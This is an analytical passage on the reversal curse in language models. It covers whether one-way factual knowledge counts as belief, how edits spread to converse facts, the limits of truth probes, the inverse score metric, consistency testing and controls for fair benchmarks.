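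A cue that helps with the reverse question without making the forward link usable would be better evidence for an unreachable belief. Meaningless filler might do this. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and its accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. They didn't test reverse questions separately. If filler also helped a model name Hawthorne from the title, the model would have stored the name somewhere the title could eventually lead to, unless it used the extra computation to go through possible composers internally.

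### Or does it have separate dispositions?

Dispositionalists hold that believing something means having suitable dispositions across many circumstances. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) names Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Marcus as influential defenders of versions that don't require conscious experience. On such a view, the model has only some of the dispositions that make up the belief about Hawthorne, and there may be no further fact about whether it "really" holds that belief.

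Interpretationists reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes Goldstein and Lederman's definition, under which a system has a belief if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. If we treat the model as rationally believing that Hawthorne wrote the book, we predict that it will answer both questions correctly, but it answers only one. We predict its answers better if we suppose only that it can get from the name to the title.

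The technical evidence also favours separate dispositions. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of two stored entries even in models that answered both ways, and Wang and Sun argue that a network may represent the same person differently when reading a name and when writing it. The strongest evidence comes from Xu, Ma and colleagues, who edited one direction of relations that Llama-3 8B had answered correctly both ways and found that the model kept its old answer in the other direction.

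A model could still hold a single belief that is stored as two entries. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France probably depends on many memories too, and it counts as one belief because the resulting dispositions reliably go together. With a one-way fact, the dispositions don't go together, since the model can answer in one direction but not the other.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) lists the reversal curse among the results that count against a simple picture of models representing the world. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that models may still have representations in such cases, but extremely complex ones that depend heavily on context. This is plausible for converses, but someone could say the same about nearly any failure. The explanation therefore needs a prediction about which contexts will work, and order in training provides one.

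It also helps to treat coherence as a matter of degree. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' degrees of belief are rarely exactly coherent but generally need only modest adjustments to become so. A small average adjustment can still hide a large failure on one kind of question, and converses are an obvious kind to check.

The best description can differ from fact to fact. For newly taught facts, a model seems to have separate dispositions to answer in each direction. For well-known facts, the largest models may sometimes fail to retrieve an answer they have stored, because their training data often contained both orders.

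### Silence and contradiction

A model can fail the reverse question without contradicting its forward answer that Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". It contradicts that answer if it denies that Hawthorne composed the piece, but not if it replies that it doesn't know who did.

A wrong name can reflect either a lack of an answer or a belief that conflicts with the forward answer. If a piece has only one composer, naming somebody else contradicts the forward answer. But a model that names a different child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer may be right. The name may also be a guess, so it helps to ask several times. A model that gives a new name each time is closer to having no answer, while one that keeps giving the same wrong name has probably learned something that conflicts with the forward fact.

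Most tests of the reversal curse count failing to answer and giving a contradictory answer as the same error, although the two have different consequences. A model that doesn't answer the reversed question is less useful as a reference, but the answers it does give may be reliable. A model that contradicts itself gives at least one false answer, and the user can't tell which from the answers alone.

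Even a model that doesn't answer the converse question has inconsistent probabilities. As Kitouni and colleagues point out, those it gives in the two directions don't fit one joint distribution. But these are probabilities of text, and a model may give a sentence a low probability because people rarely write it. A low probability for "'Abyssal Melodies' was composed by Uriah Hawthorne" therefore isn't the same as doubt about whether he composed it.

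The difference matters for tests of honesty, since a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) therefore counts a model as having a belief only if it answers related questions consistently, and reports that larger models pass this check more often. A model that knows a fact in one direction would pass if every question started from the same name, but might fail if one question started from the other name. To support attributing beliefs to models, the paper cites a finding by Meng and colleagues that a model uses an encoded fact consistently across prompts. But Meng and colleagues also reported that their edits changed a fact in only one direction, which is a large exception to that consistency.

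### What happens to the converse after an edit

Suppose a model answers "Bob" when asked for Alice's husband and "Alice" when asked for Bob's wife. A developer then edits it so that Alice's husband is Carl. If the edit works in only one direction, the model will answer "Carl" to the first question but still answer "Alice" to the second, so the correction will have made its answers inconsistent.

*Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* tested how far such an edit spreads. The researchers trained models on invented families, then made 50 edits to each model. Each edit gave a woman a new husband with the same family name as her previous one. They made each edit by fine-tuning the output weights of one MLP layer, and repeated it for each of the 12 layers. Then they asked the models for the new husband's wife, the father of the woman's children,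 and the new husband's children.

All the models learned the new husband almost perfectly, but the edit spread to related facts almost only in models that could already infer missing reverse facts. These models also preserved unrelated facts better. Across models, the accuracy of the probe for the bilinear code accounted for 94% of the variation in how far edits spread (R² = 0.939). Although the bilinear code was clearest in layers 6–9, edits spread best when made in layers 1–4, perhaps because an early edit changes a person's vector before later layers use it.

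Only one of these related facts is a true converse. If Alice marries Carl, then Carl's wife is Alice, but her children's father is still Bob. In the invented families, a mother's husband was always her children's father, so a model was right to change the father to Carl, but the same "ripple" would be a mistake for real people. The reported score averages over all the related facts, so it doesn't show how well the edit updated the converse alone.

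These were small models trained on tidy data, and the researchers say it remains open whether large pretrained models have a similar code. When others have edited larger models, the converse has mostly stayed the same.

The same problem probably affects attempts to remove knowledge. A developer might stop a model from giving a patient's diagnosis when someone asks about her by name. If some of the training text mentioned the illness before her name, the model might still name her when asked who in her town has it. This is an inference, because these experiments changed facts instead of deleting them, but it's easy to check by testing every deletion in both directions. A model that never learned the reverse link would fail the reverse question even before the edit, so its failure afterward doesn't prove that the deletion worked.

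### Reading beliefs off activations

Researchers can train a probe to predict from a model's internal vectors whether a sentence is true, rather than asking the model what it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein favour this approach, partly because a model's behaviour is limited and the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs, such as offering bets, don't work on models.

A probe may pick up something that merely correlates with truth. An earlier study tested probes by Azaria and Mitchell that had scored above 80% on common facts. Their accuracy fell to 40–60% on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even though the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

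Converse pairs would be a similar test. If a probe accepts "Ruth Adler is the mother of Simon Crane" and rejects "Simon Crane is the son of Ruth Adler", it isn't measuring one belief about the family. But passing the test wouldn't show that the model can recall the fact from either name. The reversal curse is a failure of recall, and this kind of probe measures recognition. Both sentences contain both names, so by the last word the model could have used its forward link from Ruth to Simon in either case.

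The choice of relation can also affect a test's result. Herrmann and Levinstein also use sizes as an example, and ask what we could make of a model that had very different beliefs about "seven is larger than two" and "two is smaller than or equal to seven". (The second statement is weaker than the converse of the first, so a model should believe it at least as strongly as the first.) A model can place numbers on one scale, which makes both directions easy. A probe that passed a test on numbers could still fail one on parents and children. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a belief work the same way across subjects is meant to catch such cases.

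For strong models, asking directly may be the better method. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that the probabilities models state in words are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially for the most capable models. The test still needs questions that start from each of the two related items.

### A score for pairs of questions

Testers usually report two percentages, one for forward questions and one for reverse questions. These don't show whether the model got both directions of the same facts right. Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs*, introduced an inverse score that does:

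$$\text{inverse score} = \frac{\text{pairs with both directions right}}{\text{pairs with at least one direction right}}.$$

Pairs with neither direction right drop out, because the model shows no knowledge of those facts that it could fail to reverse.

Suppose that a model answers 80 of 100 forward questions and 40 of the 100 matching reverse questions correctly. The score depends on how the two sets of correct answers overlap:

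| Overlap | Both right | At least one right | Inverse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reverse success is also a forward success | 40 | 80 | 0.50 |
| The two are independent | 32 | 88 | 0.36 |
| As little overlap as possible | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |

If f and r are the forward and reverse success rates, the independent case is

$$\frac{fr}{f + r - fr} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 + 0.4 - 0.32} \approx 0.36.$$

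A score above this means the model tends to get both directions right or both wrong. Shared storage could cause that pattern, but so could how well known a family is, because both questions are easier for a famous family than for an obscure one.

The score can't replace the two percentages. A model that gets 40% right in each direction, independently, scores only 0.25, lower than every case in the table except the last, even though it is equally accurate in both. A model that answers correctly in both directions for five facts out of 100, and in neither direction for the rest, scores a perfect 1.

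Mruthyunjaya and colleagues reported inverse scores of 15% for GPT-4 and 18% for BERT, a much smaller masked model from 2018. BERT's score may have been based on far fewer facts, so the comparison may not show a benefit of masked training. The researchers also chose their converse pairs automatically, by looking for relations that often link the same two things in opposite orders. They give "instance of" and "has part" as an example. Fido is an instance of a dog, but no dog has Fido as a part, so some answers scored as failures to reverse a relation may have been correct.

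Their score for asymmetric relations has a different weakness. A model gets credit when it completes a fact correctly but fails to complete the same relation with the names swapped. A model that gives no answer whenever the names are swapped therefore gets full credit for understanding asymmetry, even if it would accept the false reversed statement as true when shown it.

### Checking many answers against each other

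Contradictions are easier to find when a tester asks many questions about the same thing. Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, did this for the parts of 100 familiar objects, such as eggs, trees and flashlights. They turned people's sketches of these objects into 11,720 statements and asked GPT-3 and a question-answering model called Macaw whether each was true. They also asked the models about every relation between every pair of parts and checked the answers against four rules:

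- If a relation is symmetric, it holds both ways. If the bulb is next to the switch, the switch is next to the bulb.
- If it is asymmetric, it can't hold both ways. The yolk and the shell can't each surround the other.
- A statement and its converse have the same truth value. The trunk is above the roots exactly when the roots are below the trunk.
- Some relations carry over a chain. If x is inside y and y is inside z, then x is inside z.

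The violation rate, the share of cases where a rule applies and the model's answers break it, was between 19% and 43%. One model answered that the egg white both surrounds the shell and is surrounded by it, which is a contradiction rather than a missing answer. GPT-3 had particular trouble with symmetric and converse relations, and Macaw with asymmetric ones. Both models are old, but the method works on any model that can judge statements.

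Gu and colleagues also used the rules to repair the answers. A solver looks for the set of true and false labels that breaks no rule and overrides as little of the model's confidence as possible. In a simplified example, a model gives "the trunk is above the roots" a 90% chance of being true and "the roots are below the trunk" a 30% chance. The rules require both statements to have the same label. Labeling both true scores 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, and labeling both false scores 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, so the solver labels both true. The repair removed all violations and improved accuracy by 16–20%, from an original 54–59%.

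The higher accuracy suggests that the models had useful information spread across conflicting answers. But the repair happens outside the model and doesn't change its weights or its next answer. It makes the combined system coherent without making the model's beliefs, if it has any, more coherent.

A low violation rate also proves little by itself. A model that answered "false" to everything would break none of the four rules, so testers need to report accuracy as well. Since every statement contains both items, the method also doesn't test whether a model can produce one from the other.

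### Controls for a fair test

A test that aims to measure the effect of direction has to hold other things equal:

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Use true converses with one right answer | Marking a model wrong when it refuses an invalid reversal or gives another correct name |
| Match how often the training text mentions each name and uses each order | Mistaking fame for an effect of direction |
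| Match the length of the answers | Mistaking the difficulty of writing a long answer for the difficulty of recalling it |
| Teach some facts in each order of name and description | Mistaking a difference between names and descriptions for an effect of order |
| Shuffle the options in multiple-choice questions | Mistaking a preference for one position, such as option A, for knowledge |
| Ask both open and multiple-choice questions | Mistaking recognition for recall, or failed recall for complete ignorance |
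| Test with and without written reasoning and search | Mistaking an answer that the model worked out or looked up for one it had stored |

The first control guards against the over-reversal that Jeon and colleagues warned about. A person should also check a sample of the answer key, because labels can be disputed, as some were in Efeoglu and Paschke's benchmark.

Frequency is the hardest of these to control for real facts. GPT-4 scored 79% when asked to name a celebrity's parent and 33% when asked to name the parent's celebrity child, but the first question gives a famous name and the second an obscure one, so the gap may not be due to direction alone. Invented facts avoid this problem, but the model has to be taught them, usually by fine-tuning, which may not work like ordinary training. A better compromise is to use a model whose training data is public and choose real pairs of names that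 appear about equally often in each order in that data.

Exact-match scoring penalizes long answers such as descriptions. Testing with the names of paired people, such as invented couples, avoids this problem if the names have similar numbers of tokens.

Testers can borrow wording from Zhu and colleagues, who give four versions of each question about two people, such as "{person} serves as whose {relationship}?" Each has a slot for the relation word, so a tester can replace a word with its converse without changing anything else. The phrases are stilted, but that may be less of a problem than it seems in strong models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compared questions close to the source text with more natural ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant differences.

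That benchmark is a good example of how to shuffle answers. Each multiple-choice question appears eight times, with the right answer twice in each of the four positions, so a model that always chose option A would score 25%.

Tests should use both open and multiple-choice questions because either form alone can mislead. Lin and colleagues found the same contrast between the two forms in Llama-3 70B as in smaller models. They also considered whether a model might pick the right option merely because it had seen the name and the description together. If so, their order in training should not matter, but the models did well only when the name had come first. Multiple-choice scores therefore depend on direction too, even though they often hide the reversal curse.

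### Finding the answer by checking candidates

A model that reasons before it answers can find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by listing candidates and recalling each one's mother, which uses only the forward link, from son to mother.

If wrong matches are rare, the chance of success is roughly

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{source is on the list}) \times P(\text{target recalled from source}).$$

If the right person is on the model's list of candidates 60% of the time, and the model can name that person's mother 90% of the time, it will answer about 54% of such questions correctly, even if it would get none right by answering directly. The question therefore needs to narrow the candidates to a manageable number. "Name her son" will lead the model to list famous actors only if it has some reason to think he is famous, while "Who composed this piece?" could apply to thousands of people.

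Wrong matches become a problem as the list grows. With 19 wrong candidates, and a 2% chance for each that the model falsely recalls Mary Lee Pfeiffer as the mother, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - 0.98^{19} \approx 32\%.$$

Gekhman and colleagues looked at what models write when they reason about simple factual questions. The models tended to list candidate answers, recall related facts or describe a plan to search the web, which they couldn't do. They rarely wrote a chain of logical steps. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the list without the tenth king, and it still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

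They also measured the harm from false intermediate facts. On one set of questions, the final answer was correct 71.1% of the time when every recalled fact was true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong final answers, but a smaller difference remained when they compared answers to the same question. The danger in candidate checking is that the model makes up a fact that creates a match, as happened with Xavier Pendleton in Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice test.

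When reasoning narrows GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions, the model may have found the reverse answers through forward links. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* prefers to explain the gain as reasoning helping a model reach an answer it has already stored, partly because reasoning recovers far more facts that the model has encoded than facts it hasn't. But candidate checking predicts the same pattern, because it works only if the model can recall the target from the source, which is close to what the benchmark's test of encoding measures.

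Someone who only wants the right answer doesn't care how the model reaches it, so a test of a finished product should allow reasoning and search. A test of what the weights contain should exclude search and report direct answers separately from those reached by reasoning.

Editing could show whether a model answers a reverse question by checking candidates against the forward link or by retrieving a separately stored reverse link. An experimenter would choose reverse questions that the model answers correctly only when it reasons, edit the forward link for each fact, and ask the questions again. If the model had been checking candidates, it should no longer give the right answer, because that candidate would no longer match. It should still give the right answer if it had been using a stored reverse link.
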